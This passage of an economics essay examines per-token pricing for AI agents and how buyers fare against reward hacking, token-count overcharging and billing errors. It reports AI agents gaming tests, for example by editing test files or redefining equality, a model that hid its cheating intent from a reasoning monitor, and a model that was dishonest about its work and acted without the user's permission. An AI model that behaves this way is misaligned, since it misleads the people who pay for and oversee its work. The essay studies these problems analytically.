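| Reviewing every task | $2,000 |
| Unnoticed hacks, without review | $2,460 |
| Tokens used in the hacked runs | $16.40 |

If the seller refunded every hacked run, the buyer would recover less than 1% of the loss from unnoticed hacks.

The result depends heavily on the $600 average cost of an unnoticed hack. For a throwaway script, where that cost might be $10, the expected loss would be $0.41 per task, about a tenth of the token bill. Of the incidents collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild, which include many kinds of misbehavior, 79% caused no real damage or only a recoverable loss, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. The losses behind a $600 average could be similarly uneven. If 19 hacks cost $100 each and the twentieth costs $10,100, the average is $600, but a buyer might see many cheap hacks before the expensive one and conclude that review isn't worth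 the money.

A buyer can estimate its own hack rate by reviewing a random sample of finished tasks. If the true rate were 3.3%, the chance of finding no hacks in 90 reviews would be just under 5%. Ninety clean reviews, which would cost $1,800 in total, are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below the break-even point. The buyer would need a new sample after changing the model, the harness or the type of work.

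Cheaper checks can reduce the need for full review. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests that the agent can't see. Suppose these tests cost $2 per task and catch half of all hacks. At a 4.1% hack rate, the remaining hacks would cost $12.30 per task, for a total of $14.30, compared with $20 for reviewing everything and $24.60 for checking nothing. Hidden tests work best against special cases written for the visible tests, and less well against hacks that exploit how the tests run, such as redefining equality, if the hidden tests run the same way.

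### Is review the buyer's normal duty?

A seller could object that the $20 is not a cost of reward hacking. Careful companies also review code written by their own programmers, and would review an agent's code even if agents never cheated. The buyer also knows how it will use the code, so it can judge better than the seller whether an error would cost $6 or $600. On this view, a company that puts unchecked code into a tax system has caused part of its own loss. How much that would reduce a claim for damages is a legal question.

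The objection is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but reward hacking can make review itself more expensive. Reviewers normally save time by treating a passing test as evidence that the code works. If the agent may have altered the test or written code to fit it, they have to check the test as well as the code. In the example above, if this doubled the cost of review to $40, review would save the buyer money only when more than 6.7% of runs were hacks. If the $40 review also missed a third of the hacks, the break-even rate would rise to 10%. At a hack rate of 4.1%, the buyer would do better to skip review and accept an average loss of $24.60 per task, whereas a simple, reliable review would have cost $20.

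Finding a hack in a long run can be difficult. Meta's benchmark HackBench contains records of 169 runs by research agents, 41 with real hacks and 128 with hacks researchers inserted. A record averages 264 commands, and typically only one is a cheat, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*. Meta asked eight models to find the cheating commands and scored them out of 100, with lower scores for missed cheats and false alarms. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88, and six of the eight scored below 53.

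Short programs are easier to review. Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but it had only a small program to read each time. A buyer can also expose the crudest hacks with very little effort by checking changes to the test files separately. Concealment therefore adds most to the cost of review when an agent has worked alone for a long time, which is also when the buyer most wants to rely on the tests.

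Some of that concealment may come from training. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and penalized signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Buyers can write better tests and review work more carefully, but only the developer can change the training.

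## Whether the buyer can trust the token count

A buyer can tell from an agent's work whether the task is done, but not whether the bill is right. The seller runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the bill, and the buyer usually has no independent count to check it against. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party can gain at the other's expense through actions the other cannot observe.

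Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens for a buyer. If the seller charges for 1,100, it has misreported the count. If 400 tokens would have been enough, a charge for 1,000 reports the count correctly, but 600 were unnecessary. If 700 of the tokens are reasoning that the seller keeps hidden, the charge may be fair, but the buyer can't check it. If a software fault makes the seller charge twice for the same reply, the bill contains an honest error. In all four cases the bill shows only a number of tokens and an amount, so the buyer can't tell them apart.

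### How the same text can have different token counts

A seller can misreport tokens without changing a word of the reply, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", written as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead and charge for four. Models also have a token for each letter, so the seller could claim as many as eight. The seller pays to compute only the two tokens the model wrote, so the charge for any extra tokens is profit.

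The buyer could recount the reply with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but a different count would not prove an overcharge. A tokenizer splits a text in one standard way, while a model generates tokens one at a time and sometimes produces an unusual split on its own. The seller could also publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

Competition can strengthen a seller's incentive to overreport tokens. A dishonest seller could offer the same model as an honest one at 80% of the price per token but report 1.25 times as many tokens. It would earn as much per reply as the honest seller and attract customers who compare only the listed prices. A buyer who compares sellers by cost per completed task is harder to fool, because that figure includes the charge for the extra tokens.

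### How far transparency limits overcharging

Requiring sellers to disclose the probability the model gave each token could protect buyers. Many sellers restrict the model's choice of next token to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, such as 95%. If the seller reports a way of splitting the text into tokens that includes one from outside that group, the model could not have produced that split, and the buyer has grounds to dispute the bill.

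Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest seller can overcharge with any longer split that passes. As a proof of concept, they wrote a simple procedure that breaks up some of the tokens and checks whether the model could have produced the result. If it could, the procedure reports the longer split; otherwise, it reports the true one.

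In a test on replies to 600 prompts from a public chatbot platform, a seller using the procedure with a small Llama model from Meta could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model chose each token from the most likely options that together made up 99% of the probability. The maximum overcharge fell to 1.8% when that share was 95% and to 0.28% when it was 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of checking the splits, so the scheme was profitable even when the seller disclosed all the probabilities.

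These figures probably overstate the risk for coding agents. The procedure worked when the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, was above 1.0. Such settings are common in creative writing, and these figures are for a temperature of 1.3. Output also accounted for only $1.00 of the $3.98 bill in the 100-step run priced earlier, so an 11.2% overcharge on output would add 11 cents, or about 3%, to the total. If the seller disclosed nothing, though, it could report far longer splits.

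The experiments show that sellers could profit from misreporting, but they don't show that any seller does. The researchers acted as the dishonest seller themselves, using models anyone can download. One could object that a real seller would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have taken such risks, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data, and that small AI providers have less reputation to lose. The objection seems stronger for a large model developer, whose customers include companies able to investigate a suspicious bill, than for a little-known company competing on price.

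### Charging by the character

Charging by the character would remove a seller's incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. If "Damascus" costs more as four tokens than as two, the seller gains by reporting four. To prevent this, every possible split of a text must have the same price, including the split into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the total price of its characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that charging by the character is the only solution among systems that price each token and add up the prices.

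With one price for all characters, a buyer can check the charge by counting the characters in the reply. To keep its average profit margin, a seller would set the new price as follows:

Price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

At $20 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, this gives $5 per million characters.

The main drawback of this change is that the seller's profit would vary from one reply to the next. Suppose generating a million tokens costs the seller $12. A million tokens of ordinary English text contain about 4 million characters and bring in $20. In a language where the tokenizer averages two characters per token, a million tokens bring in $10, and the seller loses $2. For the small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of replies would still be profitable, depending on the original margin. The unprofitable ones had unusually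 few characters per token, as replies to prompts in languages other than English often do.

A seller could respond by serving those languages less well. It could also charge more for some characters than others, such as more for a Chinese character than a Latin letter, which the proof allows. But a seller paid by the character would earn more by developing tokenizers that fit more text into each token, which would also save computing.

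Charging by the character doesn't stop the seller from billing for needless text. A model that writes three paragraphs where one would do produces more characters as well as more tokens.

### Auditing a seller's counts

Alternatively, the seller could keep charging by the token and be tested by an independent auditor. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents such an audit as a sequential test. The auditor updates the evidence after every reply and can stop as soon as there is enough.

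The auditor sends the seller a prompt and receives a reply with its reported tokens. The auditor, who has access to the model's probabilities, then estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly the same text. The auditor does this by making the model write the text again several times, blocking any token that would lead to different words, and correcting for the effect of the blocking. The difference between the reported count and the estimate is the evidence from that reply.

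A single difference means little, because an honest count can be above or below the average. The auditor therefore keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, they multiply the score by 1 + λ × the difference, where λ (lambda) is a small weight. The table shows an invented example with λ = 0.07, the weight the researchers used for the Llama model.

| Reply | Reported tokens | Estimated tokens | Difference | Multiplier | Score |
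| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 210 | 207 | +3 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 95 | 97 | −2 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 342 | 338 | +4 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

The auditor flags the seller if the score passes 20. If the seller is honest, the differences average zero, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest seller, however long the audit runs.

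With a dishonest seller, the score tends to grow. If every reply had exactly one extra token, the score would pass 20 after 45 replies, and with three extra tokens it would do so after 16. Real replies vary more, which slows the test. In the experiments, the auditor caught simulated dishonest sellers after fewer than about 70 replies, even though they added no more than about three tokens to each reply. The auditor also tested each simulated honest seller 150 times, for up to 100 replies each time, and never flagged any of them.

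The 5% limit depends on a weight small enough to keep the score from falling below zero. Artola Velasco and colleagues used 400 sample replies to choose each weight, and no score in their experiments went negative, but an auditor with very different prompts would need to choose a new weight. The limit also applies to each audit separately, so an auditor who tested 100 honest sellers could wrongly flag up to five on average.

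A seller can't escape the audit by starting to report honestly when it begins, because the auditor can use replies and token reports that customers saved earlier. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can audit a company that runs a publicly available model, if the company reports its tokens and runs the model it advertises. With a proprietary model, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. The researchers point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that in some cases gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk AI systems, but the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, not accurate billing.

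### Reasoning the buyer cannot see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a seller may charge for this text without showing it. According to *A meter for your AI API bill*, NeverPayTwice's sales page for a program that tracks spending on Claude and OpenAI models, this reasoning is billed at the output rate even when the customer never sees it. Charging for it isn't misreporting, since the seller has to pay for the computing and the reasoning may improve the answer.

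Hidden reasoning makes the token count much harder for the buyer to check. Suppose a model writes 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 500-token answer. At $20 per million tokens, the buyer pays $0.10, of which $0.09 is for text it can't read. If the seller overstated the reasoning tokens by 20%, the charge would rise by 18%, and the buyer couldn't tell from the visible answer.

Charging by the character wouldn't help when the reasoning is hidden, because the buyer can't count the characters. The audit would work only if the seller showed the reasoning to the auditor, who needs the text to estimate how many tokens it requires. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite another auditing method, CoIn, which Sun and colleagues (2025) designed to detect tokens a seller has artificially added to hidden reasoning.

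Even an accurate token count can include reasoning that the task didn't require. An auditor who reads the reasoning can confirm its length, but would find it much harder to judge how much of it was necessary.

### Honest billing errors

Billing errors are better documented than deliberate misreporting, and some have favored the customer. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had undercounted use of its new GPT-6.2 models during their launch week. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). OpenAI did not charge them for the uncounted use.

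Other errors have gone against the customer. In July 2026, a Korean developer received a bill from Anthropic for $16.62 million. IT之家's *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a fault in the billing system and said it had never collected the money. OpenAI's status page describes a fault lasting about twelve hours in which OpenAI deducted the same charges twice from some customers' accounts. The resulting incorrect negative balances caused its systems to temporarily refuse those customers' requests. OpenAI later restored the balances.

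A faulty meter can also undermine a spending cap. *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, reports that Google was correcting overcharges for one of its Gemini models. Google had also confirmed that customers' billing caps did not work properly with the overcharged amounts.

A developer will question a bill for $16.62 million but can easily miss a 5% overcharge, because the same agent can cost twice as much from one run to the next on the same task. Known errors are therefore a poor guide to how often small ones occur.

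### Where the $1.7 million estimate comes from

The best-known estimate of smaller errors appeared in June in Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026). Outlook Business traces the story to the technology publication The Information, whose source was Vaudit, a startup that audits AI bills. The $1.7 million in disputed charges was 5% of the $34 million in invoices that Vaudit reviewed from 60 companies between March and June. Most of the disputed charges involved Anthropic's Claude Code.

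Vaudit has a commercial interest in finding errors because it charges 30% of the money it recovers, according to one of its sales pages, *You're Tracking Token Usage. Nobody's Verifying the Bill*. If sellers returned 80% of the $1.7 million, that fee would be about $408,000. The 60 companies also weren't a random sample, and companies that already suspected a problem may have been more likely to seek an audit. The 5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of errors across all AI bills.

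Vaudit's method has one advantage over checking the seller's own dashboard because it uses the customer's records. According to Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), the company recounts the tokens from the customer's records of individual requests and compares the result with the seller's records and the contract prices. This can reveal duplicate charges, wrong rates and full charges for replies that stopped partway through. It can't verify the token count for hidden reasoning, because the customer's records contain only text that the customer sent or received.

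Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly denied that billing errors were occurring and said they had seen no evidence for the claims. Yet Vaudit says that sellers, including both companies, credited about 80% of the money. This suggests that many of the claims had merit, although a seller might also give a credit to keep a large customer happy. It is also unclear what the 80% is a share of, because Vaudit describes it as a share of all the errors it identified, while Outlook Business describes it as a share of the charges that customers contested.

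The two accounts also differ on what caused the overcharges. Outlook Business attributes them to agents that kept retrying tasks they were getting wrong. Vaudit says the largest group of errors came from the sellers, and points to routing faults in April, when bills sometimes listed a different model from the one that had answered the request. It says Anthropic later confirmed a routing problem in that period. This supports Vaudit's explanation, but not necessarily its estimate of the cost.

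Vaudit flags retry loops and calls them the most common pattern it sees, so it is unclear whether the $1.7 million includes any of them. But it says it does not file claims for them, because the seller did the computing and the customer's design caused the waste. However, the customer may not have designed the agent. If an application vendor's harness lets the agent repeat itself, the buyer pays for the loop even when the model developer counts every token correctly.

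## Whether per-token pricing weakens or strengthens the incentive to reduce misbehavior

Even when the token count is right, whether anyone fixes a looping agent depends on what the seller would gain from fixing it. Per-token pricing could reduce or increase that gain, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

### The two arguments

The argument that per-token pricing weakens the incentive runs as follows:

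1. The seller profits from every token, including those in failed runs and retries.
2. Misbehavior raises the number of tokens a buyer needs for each completed task.
3. Buyers can't tell whether a bad run was bad luck or bad quality, so they pay for another attempt instead of leaving.
4. A seller that reduces misbehavior therefore pays for the improvement and then sells fewer tokens.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that paying by the token can encourage wordiness, while subscriptions can encourage sellers to save money by lowering quality.

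The argument that per-token pricing strengthens the incentive starts from the buyer:

1. Buyers want finished work, so they compare sellers by cost per completed task.
2. Waste and failure raise that cost.
3. Buyers can move to another seller without much trouble.
4. A seller that tolerates misbehavior therefore loses customers whose future business is worth more than the extra tokens.

The disagreement is mostly about how much buyers notice misbehavior and what they do about it, but sellers' incentives also differ. An application vendor that passes on token charges at cost earns nothing when its harness gets stuck in a loop. The model developer earns the profit on those tokens, although it may have no control over the harness.

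### When cutting waste pays the seller

A simple calculation shows how much depends on buyers. It is an illustration, not a result from a published study. Let T be the number of tokens per completed task, q the price per token and k the seller's cost per token. Let N be the number of tasks buyers purchase, which depends on what a task costs them, qT. Then:

Profit = (q − k) × T × N(qT)

Suppose the seller charges $20 per million tokens and spends $12 to produce them. A task that takes 500,000 tokens costs the buyer $10 and earns the seller a profit of $4. At 1,000 tasks a month, the seller earns $4,000.

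The seller now halves the tokens per task without changing the price per token. The buyer then pays $5 per task, of which the seller keeps $2, so the seller needs to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same profit. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the cost of a task falls by 1%.

| Elasticity | Tasks sold after the cut | Profit after the cut | Compared with before |
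| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.50 times |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $2,828 | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2,000 | $4,000 | The same |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | $5,656 | 1.41 times |

If demand has a constant elasticity ε, profit is proportional to T^(1 − ε), where T is the number of tokens used per task. Halving T therefore multiplies profit by 2^(ε − 1), so cutting waste raises profit only if ε is above 1.

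The result changes if the seller can reset its price. It could halve the tokens used per task and double the price to $40 per million tokens. A task would still cost the buyer $10, so buyers would still purchase 1,000 tasks. Each task would cost the seller $3 instead of $6, so profit would rise to $7,000. A seller that can choose any price gains from cutting waste whatever the elasticity of demand, as long as the improvement costs less than the computing it saves.

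If buyers can't observe T and look only at the listed price per token, they don't respond to the cut. The first row of the table shows this case, where halving the tokens halves the profit. Wasteful work that added 10% more tokens to every task would bring in another $400 a month.

By contrast, a seller whose chips are fully used gains nothing from either waste or its removal if the price is fixed. Suppose it can produce only 500 million tokens a month and has customers waiting. It earns $4,000 whether it sells 1,000 wasteful tasks or 2,000 efficient ones, because each wasted token takes the place of one that another customer would have bought.

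### How strongly buyers respond to cost

Developers of closed models, which only the developer or its partners can run, rarely change their prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models, which any company can download and run. At that rate, a closed model's price would change about once every two years, which is longer than most models stay popular. New versions also often started at about the same price as the ones they replaced. The fixed-price version of the calculation is therefore more realistic for a closed model already on sale, and the elasticity matters.

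Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities just above 1. If the true elasticity were 1.1, halving the tokens per task would raise the seller's profit by only 7%, and if it were 0.9, profit would fall by 7%. At either value, per-token pricing leaves the seller close to indifferent about reducing token use, so the cost of making the improvement could easily determine whether the seller makes it.

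The estimate is rough. It relies on daily price differences between companies that offer the same model, and closed models have almost none, so it probably describes open models better. Demirer and colleagues also could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. The elasticity could be higher over a longer period because buyers have more time to switch. The estimate also measures the response to a lower price per token, and buyers may respond less to an agent that uses fewer tokens because price lists don't show that change.

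*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, which would put the elasticity below 1. But it also found that companies with critical tasks pay high prices for models, while hobbyists and users running development pipelines switch to cheaper ones. A seller whose customers are mostly hobbyists therefore has more to gain from cutting waste than one that sells to companies with critical tasks, such as banks.

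The token bill may also be a small part of what the buyer spends. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that tokens made up 20% to 25% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and human oversight 70% to 75%. Halving the token bill would lower those costs by only about an eighth, which is unlikely to make buyers double their purchases.

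Reducing failures saves the buyer much more, because each failure also takes up someone's time. In the earlier example that counted $5 of a person's time per run, a completed task cost $13.00 at a 50% success rate, including $3.00 in tokens. The seller could halve the token bill in two ways:

| Improvement | Tokens per completed task | Buyer's full cost | Elasticity needed for the seller to gain |
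| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3.00 | $13.00 | |
| Each run uses half the tokens | $1.50 | $11.50 | Above 5.7 |
| The success rate rises to 80% | $1.50 | $7.75 | Above 1.3 |

Here the elasticity measures how much demand responds to the buyer's full cost. Both improvements reduce the seller's revenue by $1.50 per task, but raising the success rate cuts the buyer's cost by 40%, while trimming needless text cuts it by 12%. Per-token pricing therefore discourages a seller from trimming needless text much more than from making the agent reliable.

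### Whether buyers can tell bad luck from bad quality

A buyer learns little about an agent from one bad run, since the same agent can cost twice as much from one run to the next. Success rates are also hard to judge from a few tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 70%. A buyer would need to try about 290 tasks with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of engineers might do that in a few days, but a single developer might need months, and by then the seller may have changed the model.

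Outside testers can do some of this work for buyers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* plots models' success rates on business tasks against their average cost per task, so a buyer can find a cheap, reliable model without testing it. The tasks aren't the buyer's own, though, and the harness a model runs in can change its cost severalfold.

In a note of 1 November 2026, quoted by Nexithon Technologies, the research firm Gartner advised buyers to compare models on cost per successful task. It warned that comparing them on price per token "ignores the key cost drivers of token consumption and success rates".

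If most buyers followed this advice, they would notice changes in T, and the case that per-token pricing strengthens the incentive would be much better. Gartner still had to give the advice in late 2026, which suggests that many buyers were comparing listed prices, as the opposing argument assumes.

Buyers notice large bills. According to CIO Dive, nearly half of organizations in a July report from Mavvrik had taken AI spending surprises to their boards. Mavvrik sells cost-management software, so it has an interest in the problem. Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028, partly because of the move to usage-based pricing. But a board that sees only a total can't tell whether the company used its agents heavily or used wasteful ones. It may respond by capping everyone's use, which gives no advantage to the more efficient seller.

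A seller could also make its agent wordier without buyers noticing any loss of quality. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways of doing this, and all five substantially increased the billable output while the answers stayed largely as useful. An audit of the token count might catch misreported tokens, but it wouldn't catch these, because the agent really produced them. The paper proposes a check that needs only the replies. The buyer adds an instruction that would normally lengthen an answer and measures how much longer it gets. The instruction has less effect if the seller has already padded the output. The experiments don't show that any seller actually does this.

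### How easily buyers leave

Even a buyer who recognizes that an agent is wasteful may stay with it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated conversations and personalization among the things that are hard to move between sellers. It cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens.

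The share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell quickly, to 23% by July 2026. Total use of those models was still growing, so some of the shift probably came from new work going to cheaper models rather than existing customers leaving. But buyers do replace models in products they already run. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that model versions lost share inside individual applications, and that turnover among the applications did not explain this loss.

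OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and its customers are a poor sample of all buyers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* notes that they are the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and that they do not include large companies with negotiated contracts.

Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose customers probably include more established companies. In any given month up to mid-2025, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their work to one. Azure offered a limited range of models at the time, mainly from OpenAI, so the firms had fewer models to switch to.

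Some switching also puts little pressure on the seller. On OpenRouter, each new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family took demand mainly from earlier Sonnet models. A customer who leaves a wasteful model for the same company's next one gives that company a reason to release a better model, but the company keeps the customer.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching sellers can get harder even as token prices fall, because buyers build up workflows and stored text that only one seller can use. It also points out that cheap open models can limit what closed developers charge even if few buyers move. A low rate of switching is therefore weak evidence that sellers feel safe from competition.

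Competition could strengthen the incentive to reduce misbehavior. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was shifting toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness. A buyer loses less by leaving the best model when the second-best is nearly as good.

Large buyers have more to gain from switching. Blake (2026), in *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend*, reports that Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude, projected at over $1 billion a year, by more than a third and moved employees to GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had an alternative that few other customers have.

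All this evidence is about price, capability and total spending. It shows that some buyers leave, but not how many leave because an agent looped or cheated.

### Why reward hacking needs its own calculation

A reward hack can use fewer tokens than doing the task properly, unlike waste, which always adds tokens. The seller then sells fewer tokens at first, but sells more later if the buyer discovers the hack and asks for the work again.

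Another simple calculation, also an illustration, shows when a hack earns the seller more than honest work. Let h be the tokens a hack uses and w the tokens honest work would use. The buyer detects the hack with probability d and sends the task back to the same seller, whose agent then does it honestly. The expected number of tokens is h + dw. With per-token pricing, the hack brings in more revenue when this is greater than w, which means:

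d > 1 − h/w

With outcome-based pricing, the seller pays for all the computing itself. An undetected hack earns the full fee, and so does a detected one after the honest repair. The hack is then more profitable when it uses fewer tokens overall, so the condition is reversed:

d < 1 − h/w

Suppose honest work uses 1 million tokens and a hack uses 400,000. The seller charges either $20 per million tokens or $20 per result, and spends $12 on computing per million tokens. Honest work earns the seller a profit of $8 either way.

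| Share of hacks the buyer detects | Profit from a hack, per-token pricing | Profit from a hack, outcome-based pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $5.60 | $11.60 |
| 60% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $10.40 | $4.40 |

A buyer who detects more hacks makes hacking less profitable under outcome-based pricing but more profitable under per-token pricing, where each detected hack leads to a second paid run. Paying for results is therefore a poor defense against hacking when the buyer's checks are weak.

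If an agent tries for a long time before it hacks, as in the thirty-step run priced earlier, h can be larger than w. Such a hack brings in more revenue under per-token pricing, even if nobody detects it.

The amounts involved are small, however. At a 90% detection rate, a hack earns the per-token seller $2.40 more than honest work. Gray Swan measured a hack rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its tests. At that rate, the extra profit would average about 10 cents per task, compared with $8 from honest work.

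The calculation also leaves out lost customers, clawbacks (payments the seller has to return) and damages, any of which could outweigh the gain. Suppose each lost customer would have bought another 1,000 tasks, worth $8,000 in profit. If one in 3,000 detected hacks drove a customer away, the average loss per detected hack would exceed the per-token seller's extra $2.40.

Under outcome-based pricing, a seller earns an extra $3.60 from a hack that buyers detect 30% of the time. The seller would lose that gain if buyers later discovered about a quarter of the missed hacks and got their fees back. It would also lose the gain if a missed hack did $600 of damage and it had to pay even 1% of that. A seller that expects neither to refund fees later nor to pay for damage has the most reason to tolerate hacks.

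Sellers decide how much to spend on preventing hacks, not whether each one happens. A model developer makes most of that decision in training. It usually sells the same model by the token, through subscriptions and to vendors that charge for results, so its incentive to prevent hacks depends on its mix of customers. One buyer's pricing will have little influence on how the model behaves.

### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

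In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. In a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. The case shows how a seller's decisions about token use can affect quality, although most of the evidence concerns subscriptions.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model reasoned less before it acted. It said high effort sometimes took so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it helped users stay within their limits. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

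Anthropic made the second change, on 26 March, to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour. By then the cached copy of the conversation had expired, so Anthropic planned to remove old reasoning once before processing the conversation again. Because of a bug, the software removed it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and it repeated itself. The repeated removals also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

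Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. It instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. On 23 April, it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

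Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret part of this episode as cost-saving. They rely on an earlier public explanation by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, rather than on the postmortem. Cherny had pointed to the medium default and a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that these changes were meant to reduce token use and delays, but argue that users got worse work while the provider's profits rose. They present the case as preliminary evidence that an agent's behavior follows its provider's financial interest, but give no figures for what Anthropic saved.

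Some users had the same suspicion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who thought "latency" was an excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. It acknowledged in a statement to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

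The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that reasons less is both faster and cheaper to run, and Anthropic could have wanted both. Anthropic restored high effort while computing was still scarce, which is some evidence against a pure cost-saving motive, although a company that feared losing customers might have done the same.

If Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are right about the case, the pressure they describe comes from flat fees, as their own argument about subscriptions would predict. A subscriber pays the same fee whether the model reasons a lot or a little, so lower effort saves the seller money. Under per-token pricing, lower effort would have reduced Anthropic's revenue, so the case is not an example of per-token pricing rewarding waste.

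The caching bug used up subscribers' allowances and used more of Anthropic's computing capacity. Under per-token pricing, customers would have paid for the extra processing, and Anthropic would have earned more because of its own mistake. In its postmortem, Anthropic announced the reset for subscribers but mentioned no refund for customers who paid by use.

The episode also supports the claim that buyers struggle to tell bad luck from bad quality, since even Anthropic had difficulty. When it began investigating in early March, it could not at first distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Stella Laurenzo, an outside analyst, examined 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls to document the decline, according to InfoQ. Few customers have that much data or would make the effort. A Reddit user quoted in the same article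 said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but may not notice it in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

Customers did put pressure on Anthropic. After they complained, it reversed the default and promised broader tests and more gradual releases. Several users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and Nolan saw a risk that others would move to OpenAI's Codex. But nobody has published a count of the customers who left, and Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the default.

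### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide that a misbehaving model isn't worth selling. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

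Both faults matter to a buyer who pays by the token, because a false report hides a failed run, and the buyer pays for the extra work when an agent does more than the user asked. If OpenAI had cared only about short-term token sales, it would have had little reason to hold back a more capable model with these faults.

The decision shows that other considerations can outweigh immediate revenue, but it doesn't show which ones did. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped them to users. OpenAI could have made the same choice out of concern about customers, lawsuits or its own systems, or out of a commitment to safety unrelated to money. It also sells subscriptions, so the case provides little evidence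 about per-token pricing in particular.

The cost to OpenAI was probably also limited, because it kept selling its existing models and released the GPT-6.2 models in November. Zeff describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, so it is weak evidence of how companies handle ordinary problems such as agents that loop or occasionally alter a test.

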